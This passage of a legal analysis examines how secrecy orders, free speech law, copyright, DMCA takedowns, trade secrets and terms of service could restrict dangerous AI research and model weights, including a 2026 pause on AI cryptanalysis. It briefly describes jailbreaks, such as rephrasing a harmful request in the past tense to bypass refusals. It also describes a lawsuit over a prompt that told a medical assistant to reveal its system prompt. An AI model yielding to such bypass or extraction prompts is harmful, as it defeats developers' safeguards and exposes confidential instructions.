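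Davida's university protested publicly, and the government lifted his order in June. Nicolai and his partners also went to the press, but their order lasted until October. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, later attributed the Davida order to a bureaucratic error. No court ruled on either order. The inventors won because the agency gave in to bad publicity, but publicity is poor protection for an inventor whose work is too technical to attract press coverage. The risk of similar publicity may also make agencies hesitate to use the Act against academics.

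The NSA then sought cooperation from researchers. In 1981 a study group set up by the American Council on Education, an association of universities, recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publishing them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Many researchers cooperated, but one person who didn't could still make a paper public. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper on new encryption methods by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle. The NSA asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. A reviewer who already had a copy gave it to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

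### Nuclear secrets

The Atomic Energy Act goes much further than the Invention Secrecy Act. It bars patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons. Anyone who makes an invention useful in producing or using nuclear material must report it to the government within 180 days, unless they describe it in a patent application. The Act also treats information on the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel as "restricted data" from the moment someone thinks of it, even if the government hasn't reviewed an application or issued an order. Lawyers call such information "born secret". It stays restricted unless the government declassifies it.

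The government tested that rule in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. The journalist Howard Morland had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from interviews and unclassified sources, and the Energy Department asked a court to stop the magazine from printing his account. Judge Robert Warren doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb at home, but thought it could help a country that was trying to develop one. He issued an injunction that March, reasoning that wrongly limiting the magazine's freedom would be less harmful than wrongly allowing an article that might contribute to nuclear war.

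The injunction lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published Morland's article in November. No appeals court decided whether the government can constitutionally treat private individuals' ideas about weapons as secret.

A "born secret" rule for AI would be harder to justify and enforce than the nuclear rule. When Congress first wrote the nuclear rule, in 1946, almost everyone in the country who knew how to build a bomb had worked for the government. A bomb also needs rare material that the government can guard. Knowledge of machine learning is spread across companies and universities worldwide, and most of it has harmless uses. A rule limited to something narrow, like methods for designing pathogens, would be closer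 to the nuclear case.

### Applications in other countries

Britain, Germany and China also screen patent applications. The British patent office can block publication if the information might endanger national security or "the safety of the public". The second ground could cover a method that helps criminals make a poison, even if the method has no military value. Germany withholds a narrower set of applications, those containing state secrets whose disclosure could seriously harm the country's external security. In China, an invention that affects the state's security or vital interests stays secret, and any invention made there must pass a confidentiality review before anyone applies to patent it abroad. An applicant who skips the review cannot get a Chinese patent on the invention.

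None of these systems gives the authorities a general power over research that nobody tries to patent.

### Research that never reaches the Patent Office

The Invention Secrecy Act also depends on someone filing a patent application, which severely limits its use for AI. The leading labs mostly keep their training methods as trade secrets and file few applications, so the patent office has little to screen. A lab that keeps a method secret doesn't spread it, but the lab can still build the dangerous model, sell access to it or publish its weights.

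The Act also doesn't cover a researcher who publishes without seeking a patent. In practice, it doesn't stop one who publishes first and files later either, because US law gives inventors a year to apply after their own publication. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman did this with RSA, the encryption method that later protected much of the internet. *Scientific American* published a description in August 1977, and they applied for a patent in December, when a secrecy order would have achieved nothing. AI researchers often post a paper as soon as they finish it, so a new AI method would probably also be public before a secrecy order could be issued, even if its inventors wanted a patent.

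RSA also shows how long secrecy can hold back a mathematical idea. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found essentially the same method in 1973. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, but RSA's three inventors found it independently only four years after Cocks. Although four years is a long time in AI, several labs now work on similar problems with similar tools, so somebody else may find a secret method much sooner.

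The government can impose a secrecy order no matter who owns the invention, and the order applies before any harm occurs, whereas damages are awarded afterward. But it binds only the applicant and others who know of the order. As a way to stop a capability from spreading, it works best on an invention that a single person has made, has told few people about and wants to patent.

### Free speech and wider controls on AI research

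Congress could close the gap by requiring labs to submit certain AI research to the government before publishing it, whether or not they want a patent. The main legal obstacle is the First Amendment. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop speech in advance instead of punishing it afterward. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying the restraint.

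Secrecy orders on private inventors, known as John Doe orders, are already open to this objection. Officials issue them without going to a judge, and they can last for decades. Aftergood (2013), in *Number of Secret Inventions Grew Last Year*, thought they might be particularly vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, though apparently nobody had yet brought one to court. The government's best defense is that nobody has to apply for a patent, but this is weakened by the fact that private inventors get no warning that their work might be sensitive, as Nestor notes, and learn of the danger only after they have filed. The government could not use even that defense for a law covering all AI research, since the law would bind people who had not asked the government for anything.

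In 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that export rules were unconstitutional to the extent that they required private scientists to get a license before disclosing their ideas about cryptography. The rules stayed in force, and in the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged them because he wanted to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint on his source code. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

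Supporters of controls can answer that some technical information is dangerous enough to justify a restraint, as Judge Warren held in the *Progressive* case. This argument is strongest when the government can identify a specific document and a specific grave harm, and much weaker when an official must decide which of thousands of machine-learning papers might someday help someone dangerous.

They can also argue that software does things as well as expressing ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did. This argument fits model weights better than research papers, because people download weights almost entirely to run them. The law on weights is unsettled, but a limit on releasing the weights of a dangerous model would probably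 have a better chance in court than a ban on explaining how to train one.

A third answer is to regulate experiments instead of publications. The government already limits who may handle certain pathogens, and it could similarly restrict tests of a model's ability to design one. Conduct is harder to separate from speech in mathematics. When researchers use a model to look for a flaw in a cipher, the experiment consists of reasoning and calculation, and its result is an argument.

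The government faces the fewest constitutional problems when researchers have agreed to the restriction. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writings for review, and he lost his earnings from a book he had published without submitting it. Contracts with AI labs could contain similar promises, which would bind the labs that signed and their cleared employees, but not a university group or a foreign company that made the same discovery.

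### The cryptography pause of 2026

In 2026 the NSA again asked researchers to hold back, this time because AI had become good at finding weaknesses in encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the agency and a government AI-testing center that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the research.

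VandeHei found it unclear whether all three companies then paused their work. But according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two unnamed sources told Reuters that all three had, and that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had been nearly at a standstill since November.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings, are not publishing their methods, and are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat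 to the public and do not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

The public record shows only a request for the pause, and none of these accounts identifies a statute, court order or secrecy order behind it. The Invention Secrecy Act would apply only if a company had filed a patent application, and a company is unlikely to try to patent a newly discovered flaw in a cipher. The companies also appear to have withheld their methods and restricted their models voluntarily, although they consulted the government about what to disclose. They need no legal power over anyone else to do this, because they control the findings and the models.

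The NSA is considering stricter rules, which Reuters' sources said would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, give the agency a first look at significant code-breaking results, and limit what commercial users can do. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Ordinary classification would not be enough on its own, because the executive order governing it covers only information the government owns, produces or controls. One source said that some foreign cryptographers could still have their own work classified and lose access to it. This could happen if, for example, a lab did the work under a government contract.

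A request from the NSA is still hard for a large AI company to refuse. The government is a customer, and in June it used export controls to make Anthropic restrict two models at short notice. VandeHei compares the agency's review of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of those models. A company can challenge an order in court, but it has little to challenge if it agreed to an informal request. The public also cannot find out what the agency asked for.

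Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's role, saying on a podcast that encryption is a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, agrees only in part. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports closer coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure of flaws in systems people are using. But she argues that slowing the research itself is a mistake, because people come to trust cryptography when it survives attacks, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. The joint statement cites this argument with approval, which is awkward for companies that had reportedly stopped such research at the government's request.

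The security expert Christopher Soghoian raised a similar objection, telling Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. One of Reuters' sources gave figures that partly support him, saying that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

Delay helps more here than it would for most dangerous research, because a defense already exists. Every month that an attack stays unknown gives banks, browsers and governments another month to switch to post-quantum encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. This is a strong reason to keep a known attack secret for a while, as Goldwasser would allow, but a weaker reason to stop looking for others. If the new standards have a flaw too, defenders need to find it before everyone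 has switched to them.

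## Who owns model weights and outputs

Developers usually restrict the use of a finished model through a license, which can bind people who have no contract with the developer only if the developer owns a right in what it licenses. For example, a playwright who owns the copyright in a new play can let a theater stage it on condition that nobody cuts the last act, but anyone can stage *Hamlet* without permission because it is out of copyright.

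If an AI developer held copyright in its model's weights, it could sue for infringement when someone broke the conditions of its license. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a hobbyist had given away software for controlling model trains under a license that required anyone who redistributed it to credit the authors and describe any changes. A company copied the code without doing either. The Federal Circuit held that these terms were conditions of the permission, so breaking them could be copyright infringement and not just breach of contract.

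Henderson and Lemley explain that even the owner of a valid copyright can sue for infringement only over license terms tied to the rights that copyright grants, such as copying and adapting. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another appeals court held that players of the online game *World of Warcraft* who used a program to play for them had broken their agreements with Blizzard, the game's owner, but had not infringed its copyright. A ban on designing weapons with a model looks more like Blizzard's ban on such programs than like a duty to credit authors.

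### Copyright in weights

No American court is known to have decided whether a developer can own a copyright in model weights. Chae and colleagues, relying on Henderson and Lemley, think it unlikely that a developer can.

One reason model weights may not qualify for copyright is that copyright requires a human author. Under the Copyright Office's 2023 guidance, a person must have had creative control over a work and "actually formed" its traditional elements of authorship. A developer chooses the training data, the model's design and the training method. An algorithm then sets the weights, which are billions of numbers that no engineer chooses individually or could predict. The Office compares someone who prompts an image generator to a patron telling an artist what to paint, and Henderson and Lemley think a developer controls the weights no more closely than that. For instance, a developer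 who wants a model with particular political views collects text that expresses them and trains the model until its answers shift.

Courts have upheld the rule that copyright requires a human author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court refused copyright protection for a picture that the computer scientist Stephen Thaler said his machine had made on its own, and the Supreme Court later declined to hear the case.

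The second reason is that weights are functional. Copyright does not extend to a "method of operation", and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. But software is functional too, and in *Apple v. Franklin* (1983) an appeals court held that copying a program's object code, the ones and zeros that a chip executes, infringes copyright even though people cannot read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a mechanical translation of a text that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote a text that training translates into weights. This is a fair answer, but it depends on the first reason, that weights have no human author. If they had one, being functional would probably not be enough to disqualify them from copyright.

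### The case for a right in weights

The best argument for human authorship of model weights is an analogy to photography. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde, although a camera had formed the image, because the photographer had chosen the pose, costume and lighting. AI developers also choose how much poetry and code to train on, write examples of good answers, and pick the best of several versions. Someone who writes a thousand dialogues in an invented comic voice and fine-tunes a small model on them has a decent claim to have shaped the result.

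The copyright claim is weaker for the weights of a large general model, because most training choices aim at better performance rather than expression, and expense and effort do not qualify a work for copyright. In a January 2025 report on AI outputs, the Copyright Office accepted that people can own their expression where it remains perceptible in an output. By that test, a developer would have to identify expression of its own that a person could still perceive in the weights.

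A developer might instead claim the weights as a compilation. Copyright protects a selection of other people's material, such as a poetry anthology, if the selection is creative. The Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) that an ordinary phone book does not qualify. Many developers start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filter it automatically for quality. Henderson and Lemley doubt that taking nearly everything on the internet is creative enough, though deliberate decisions about what to filter out might be. Even then, the copyright would cover the dataset, and it would extend to the weights only if the developer showed that they are substantially similar to the dataset, which they rarely are.

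Henderson and Lemley also consider a developer that writes some text, trains its model until it has memorized the text, and then claims that anyone who copied the weights had copied the text. They doubt that any developer would try this in court, because authors and publishers who sue AI companies already argue that models contain copies of their works, and the companies deny it.

British law offers a more promising route. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the copyright in a computer-generated work without a human author belongs to whoever made "the arrangements necessary" for its creation, which describes a developer well. But the work must be an original literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work. British courts now define originality as the author's own intellectual creation, which is hard to apply to a work with no author. Courts have rarely used the provision, and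 the government raised the possibility of abolishing it in a consultation that opened in December 2024.

The European Union has a separate database right that requires investment but not creativity. It lasts 15 years and lets the maker stop others from extracting a substantial part of the contents. A training dataset could qualify, but weights are a poor fit because the law defines a database as a collection of independent items, and a single weight means nothing apart from the others. The investment must also go into collecting or checking existing material, whereas training creates new numbers. Only makers based in the EU can hold the right, so it could help the French company Mistral but not OpenAI.

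In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court protected model weights under unfair competition law rather than copyright. The video app Douyin had trained a model to turn users' photos into comic-style drawings, and the court ruled in its favor against a rival app whose filter used nearly the same model structure and parameters. Unfair competition law works against a business that copies a competitor's product, but it was not designed for a criminal who downloads a model to write malware.

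### Other people's works in the weights

Courts have said more about whether weights infringe other people's copyrights than about whether developers own them. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorized song lyrics, because simple prompts made them reproduce the words, and it treated the memorized lyrics as copies inside the model. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled that Stability AI's image generator was not an "infringing copy" of Getty Images' photographs, a decision Getty has appealed. The two rulings differ partly on the evidence. According to *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026), a survey of AI lawsuits by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, the London court had no proof of a memorized photograph. The Decoder's *German court deepens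 the split on AI and copyright* presents the rulings as a direct conflict.

On the Munich court's view, a songwriter could in principle stop a developer from distributing weights, even if the developer could not stop anyone else from distributing them. This would be an odd way to contain a dangerous model, because the songwriter's claim depends on whether the model can reproduce lyrics, not on whether it can design a pathogen. Most songwriters would also accept payment, and a developer could retrain the model to stop reproducing the lyrics without making it any safer.

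### Outputs and code

Developers have an even weaker claim to outputs than to weights, and most don't make one. OpenAI's terms assign to the user any rights the company has in an answer. Anthropic's do the same "subject to your compliance" with its terms. If a customer breaks those terms, Anthropic can keep only the rights that exist, and there may be none. The Copyright Office gives the example of a user who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The machine determines the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure, so nobody owns the result.

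If anyone owns part of an output, it is usually the user. In 2023 the US Copyright Office registered a graphic novel, *Zarya of the Dawn*, as a compilation because its author had written the story and arranged the pictures. It refused to protect the AI-generated pictures. A user may also own the prompt, if it is creative enough. These rights don't help a developer that wants to stop distillation. Sokhansanj objects to changing the law for that purpose because the change would let AI labs control later uses of text they did not write.

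The code that runs a model is the part most likely to be validly copyrighted, because programmers write it. That copyright gives developers little control over published weights, since people can run them with other software. Even if a developer used an unusual file format to tie its weights to its own code, others could study the format and write a compatible program. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Google could lawfully reuse part of the Java programming interface in Android.

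### Takedown notices

Despite these doubts, copyright gives developers a quick way to get files removed from websites. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 shields a website that hosts users' files from paying damages for users' infringements if it promptly removes material after a copyright owner sends a takedown notice. No judge is involved, and a host may act within hours.

A notice must identify the copyrighted work and the location of the infringing copy. The sender must state that the information in the notice is accurate and that they believe in good faith that the owner has not authorized the use. Only the statement that the sender is authorized to act for the owner of the right is made under penalty of perjury. The sender does not have to register the copyright or prove that it is valid.

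A notice can therefore work even when the underlying right is doubtful. A host keeps its legal protection by removing the file. If it refuses, it risks liability over an unsettled question of copyright law for a user who may pay it nothing. The sender also risks little. The DMCA makes people liable for knowingly false notices, but a company that sincerely believes it owns its weights has not sent one, even if a court later disagrees. In 2023 Meta sent notices against leaked copies of its Llama model, and hosts removed some of them.

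The user can answer with a counter-notice, stating under penalty of perjury a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. The host then has to restore the file after 10 to 14 business days, unless the sender of the original notice files a lawsuit. For an American work, the owner must apply to register the copyright and wait for the Copyright Office to accept or refuse before suing. A counter-notice can therefore force a developer to submit its doubtful claim to an examiner and then a judge. The developer could still sue after a refusal, but its case would start out weaker. A developer may reasonably let one file return rather than risk a ruling that nobody can own weights.

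Hosts may also become less willing to comply with weak notices. In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), the Supreme Court made it harder to hold internet companies liable for their customers' infringements, so hosts may have less to fear from a lawsuit if they ignore a notice. Many will probably still comply out of habit or because their own rules require it. Copyhype (2026) quotes the law professor Guy Rub's prediction that copyright owners might rely more on claims of direct infringement after the ruling.

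A takedown removes only one copy from one host. It also doesn't help against someone who downloaded the model lawfully and then misused it, because there may be no unlawful copy online to remove.

### Technical locks

Section 1201 of the DMCA separately bans circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. The ban applies even if no one sends a notice. It looks useful for AI safety because a model's refusal training could count as a lock, and a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around that training) could count as circumventing it.

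Henderson and Lemley think that argument would fail. A lock has to control access to a copyrighted work or protect a copyright owner's rights in one, and a refusal to explain how to make a bomb does neither. Refusals are also so fragile that people can bypass them by accident. In one experiment they cite, putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get around a refusal. In 2024 the Copyright Office considered whether safety researchers needed an exemption from section 1201. It concluded that no exemption was needed because bypassing guardrails, or removing them by fine-tuning, was not circumvention.

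AI companies have reason to welcome a narrow reading of section 1201, because plaintiffs can also use it against them. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York rejected a publisher's claim that OpenAI had circumvented a lock by ignoring robots.txt, a file website owners use to ask automated programs to stay away. According to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, this was the first such ruling in AI copyright litigation.

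Section 1201's ban would fit encrypted weights better. A developer might ship a model on phones or to a customer's data center, encrypted so that only approved hardware could run it. Breaking that encryption would resemble breaking the encryption on a DVD. But section 1201 protects only copyrighted works, so the developer would again have to show that it owned a copyright in the weights, or in something else the encryption protected.

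### Weights as trade secrets

Trade secret law avoids both objections to copyright, because a secret needs no human author and can be purely functional. Under the federal statute, information qualifies if it has economic value because others do not generally know it and cannot readily work it out, and if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Tishler (2026) writes in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that the weights of leading models and the private methods that produced them comfortably meet this definition.

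To decide whether the owner of a trade secret took reasonable precautions, a court looks at what the owner did to protect it. Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI* lists the precautions that Elon Musk's company xAI described when it sued OpenAI. Only a small group of engineers and executives could see the code of its Grok model, employees needed more than a password to reach cloud storage, and the company monitored unusual downloads. Precautions like these also make theft harder, so a developer should want them even without the legal benefit. But the legal standard is modest, and a developer could meet it without being able to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

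The owner can sue anyone who takes the secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery or breaking a promise of confidentiality. It can also sue anyone who receives the secret and knows, or has reason to know, that it came from a thief. A court can award damages and issue an injunction. In extraordinary cases, it can have officers seize property without warning the defendant, to keep the secret from spreading. The federal statute also covers conduct abroad if part of the wrongdoing took place in the United States. In *Motorola v. Hytera* (2024), an appeals court relied on this to let Motorola recover for a Chinese company's worldwide radio sales. If the weights are only on one stolen laptop, these remedies might stop them from spreading further.

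The exception for independent discovery matters much more for training methods than for weights, where it hardly matters because nobody would arrive at the same billions of numbers by chance. The law also permits reverse engineering, which means working out how a lawfully obtained product was made. Henderson and Lemley cite researchers who used the answers of closed models to recover exact values from part of their internal structure, although they could not recover most of the weights.

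A developer that publishes its weights can no longer claim them as a trade secret, whatever the license says about their use. It can still keep other things secret, such as its training data, but a malicious user doesn't need these to run the model. Weights shared privately, for example with a cloud company or a government agency, can remain a trade secret if the recipient promises to protect them.

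A thief can also destroy a trade secret by publishing it. In 1999 a program for unlocking DVDs appeared on the internet, and the industry group that licensed the encryption sued people who had posted it, including Andrew Bunner. A California appeals court ruled for Bunner in 2004 because, by the time the trial judge issued an injunction, so many people had copied the program that the information was probably no longer secret. The original thief remains liable, but people who later find the secret in public generally are not. If someone posted stolen weights and thousands of people downloaded them before the developer went to court, an injunction against the thief would leave the model in circulation.

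### Confidentiality agreements and departing staff

Most people who know an AI company's secrets learned them at work. Companies therefore have employees, contractors and business partners sign confidentiality agreements. These agreements are evidence that the company took reasonable measures to protect its secrets, and they make disclosure a breach of duty, which counts as improper means under trade secret law. xAI also asked departing employees to certify that they had returned or deleted all confidential material. It alleges that one engineer, Xuechen Li, violated this certification almost immediately after signing it.

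These agreements control files much better than they control what people remember. An engineer who leaves cannot legally take the weights, but may use general skills and experience in the next job, and the line between skill and secret is often unclear. Tishler imagines a researcher who knows which prompts best draw out a model's abilities and uses that knowledge to run a rival's distillation project. She thinks the prompting method could be a trade secret, even if the researcher takes no files and each prompt is harmless on its own. It is especially hard to keep such a person from joining a competitor in California, where many AI companies are based, because the state does not enforce most noncompete agreements.

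xAI found out how much a company must prove against the new employer. Its suit against OpenAI concerned eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, some of whom had allegedly taken confidential files. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit because xAI had not pointed to any misconduct by OpenAI itself, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports. xAI tried again. In June Lin dismissed the new version without permission to amend it, finding that asking new hires to talk about their past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)). Tishler, commenting on the first ruling, said that even downloaded files are not enough without evidence that OpenAI received and used the secrets. xAI sued Li separately, and it could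 at least point to his own conduct.

Secrecy also harms safety, because an employee who sees a dangerous capability may be afraid to report it. Federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to the government or to a lawyer, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation of law, and building a dangerous model may not violate any law. California's 2025 law on frontier AI partly fills this gap by protecting certain safety staff who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks.

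### The theft of Google's AI secrets

The main criminal case concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. Meanwhile he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founding another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

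The files Ding took described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They did not include a model. The files could help a company train powerful models, but only after it had obtained or built the hardware, so stolen weights would be useful much sooner.

In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, which made up half of the verdict, because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). The seven theft counts stood. Each carried up to ten years in prison, but in September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months and ordered him to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution (Business Today's *Ex-Google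 engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026)). Ding is appealing.

At trial, his lawyer argued that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files (Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*). If so, the secrets may not have spread, but Google did little to prevent it. According to the indictment, Ding avoided detection by pasting material into a notes program on his laptop and converting it to PDF files. Google found the uploads only at the end of 2023, more than a year and a half after they began, when it learned that he had presented his start-up to investors in Beijing. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). A more capable thief would have had plenty of time to pass on the files.

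The government can also impose sanctions on people abroad. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, Zhisuan, and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor. It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which requires sanctions on foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer invest in these five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. This could seriously hurt a firm that needs American money, but it would do little to a government laboratory that had obtained a model's weights.

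### Scraping, jailbreaks and secret outputs

A distiller never sees the teacher model's weights, so a developer that claims distillation is trade secret theft has to identify a secret in the model's answers. This is difficult because the developer gives those answers to anyone with an account. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compares a distiller to a student who attends all of a professor's public lectures and builds a shorter course from the notes.

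The best precedent for developers is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). Compulife ran a website that gave free life insurance quotes from its own database. A competitor used a program to query the site automatically and collected more than 43 million quotes in four days. The Eleventh Circuit held that the collection as a whole could be a trade secret, even though any visitor could see any single quote and no single quote was secret. It also held that using a program to gather more quotes than any human could might be improper means, and compared this to photographing a secret from an aircraft. After a second trial court ruling, the Eleventh Circuit upheld a finding of misappropriation in 2024.

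Tishler thinks a court could easily apply the same reasoning to distillation, which also depends on huge numbers of automated queries. Sokhansanj disagrees, because Compulife's competitor copied a private database and a distiller does not. He seems right about ordinary answers. Enough of Compulife's quotes amounted to the database because each was a piece of it, but a model's answers are not pieces of its weights and cannot be assembled into them. To use *Compulife*, a developer would have to persuade a court that the model's overall ability is a secret, even though the developer sells that ability to the public.

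The developer's case would be stronger if the distiller had obtained something ordinary customers cannot see. Sokhansanj's examples are a model's full hidden reasoning and the exact probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. The case would also be stronger if the distiller had used false identities, since misrepresentation is a form of improper means. Tishler considers it an open question whether breaking a ban on distillation in the terms of service is enough to turn lawful reverse engineering into theft.

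A ruling for developers could also affect companies other than the distiller. Tishler describes a start-up that builds a product on a free open-weight model and later learns that the model's maker had distilled it unlawfully. The start-up might be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, where the model came from. A trade secret claim would then work against companies that a contract doesn't cover, at least careful ones. But publishing the weights might have made the alleged secret public, leaving nothing to protect.

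Companies have tried to extend the same theory to jailbreaks. In 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system that answers doctors' medical questions, sued its competitors Pathway Medical, Doximity and Veracity Health. It accused Pathway of tricking the system into revealing its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model before a user's first question. One message asked whether an antibiotic belonged to a certain class and then told the system to reveal its instructions. OpenEvidence called this theft of trade secrets. It also made a claim under section 1201, treating the system's safeguards as a lock (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI trade secret case*). Pathway replied that OpenEvidence had not identified any trade secret and that its site was open to the public.

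No court resolved the argument. After Doximity bought Pathway, OpenEvidence dropped its suit against Pathway in October 2025 and planned to make the same allegations against Doximity (Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025)). A week later, OpenEvidence told a court that it had settled with Veracity (Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025)). The Veracity case is probably the jailbreaking suit that Sokhansanj says settled before a judge considered the merits. He reports that observers found the trade secret claim in that suit highly questionable.

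Even a clear win for OpenEvidence would not have made most dangerous jailbreaks unlawful. A system prompt is the developer's own information and may be valuable to a competitor, but someone who jailbreaks a model to learn how to make a nerve agent usually gets chemistry facts that the developer does not own and never kept secret.

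## When a license or terms of service binds a user

A developer that owns no rights in its weights or outputs can still sue a user for breaking terms the user accepted. To get a useful remedy, the developer has to show that the user agreed to the terms and that this particular user broke them. It also has to persuade the court that federal copyright law does not preempt the claim and that the court can grant that remedy.

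### Clicking "I agree"

American courts generally enforce online terms even if the user never read them, as long as the website gave reasonable notice of the terms and the user did something that signaled agreement. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) cites a study in which only 0.2 percent of internet users opened the terms.

A "clickwrap" page requires the user to tick a box or press a button marked "I agree", and courts routinely hold users to the terms. A "browsewrap" page links to the terms and counts any use of the site as acceptance, which is usually not enough to bind the user. Many sign-up pages fall in between, with a line near the button stating that anyone who continues accepts the terms. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and neighboring states, refused to hold a customer to terms presented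 this way. Under one notice, signing up counted as agreement, but the button beneath it read "Continue".

AI companies can easily meet this standard, and Henderson and Lemley found that many did. Anthropic required new users to accept its terms to open an account. Meta and Stability AI required people to click to agree before downloading weights from their official pages. But people can often access a model without agreeing to anything. As of October 2024, ChatGPT worked without a login, and Stability AI ran a Hugging Face page where visitors could use its image generator without seeing a link to any terms. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California rejected Meta's contract claim against a company that had collected public Facebook and Instagram posts, because the posts were visible without logging in.

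Newman and Sawicki studied 86 generative AI tools and found terms attached to every one. The overwhelming majority let the provider change the terms at any time. A developer might want to change them after discovering a new dangerous capability, but editing a web page does not automatically bind existing users. The Ninth Circuit held in *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007) that a telephone customer had not accepted new terms that the company had posted online without telling him. Someone who downloaded a model under an old license has an even better argument that they did not accept new terms, because they may never visit the developer's website again.

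### Proving a breach

A ban on designing biological weapons is definite enough for a judge to apply, while a ban on "harmful" uses leads to a long argument about what counts as harm. Even a clear term can be hard to enforce if the breach depends on what the user did after getting an answer. For example, a model might write a polite email asking a customer to update their payment details. The terms would allow a bank employee to send that email but not a fraudster, and no one could tell from a record of the prompt and the answer which of them had used the model.

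The developer of a hosted model at least has that record and the name on the account, though the name may be false. The developer of an open-weight model normally has neither, so it would have to find the malware or the fake image, work out which model produced it, and then connect it to somebody who had accepted the license.

### One file, three people

Suppose a student clicks "I agree" on a developer's page and downloads a model's weights. The license forbids using the model to write malware and requires anyone who shares the weights to pass on the same terms. If she writes malware with the model, the developer can sue her for breach of contract.

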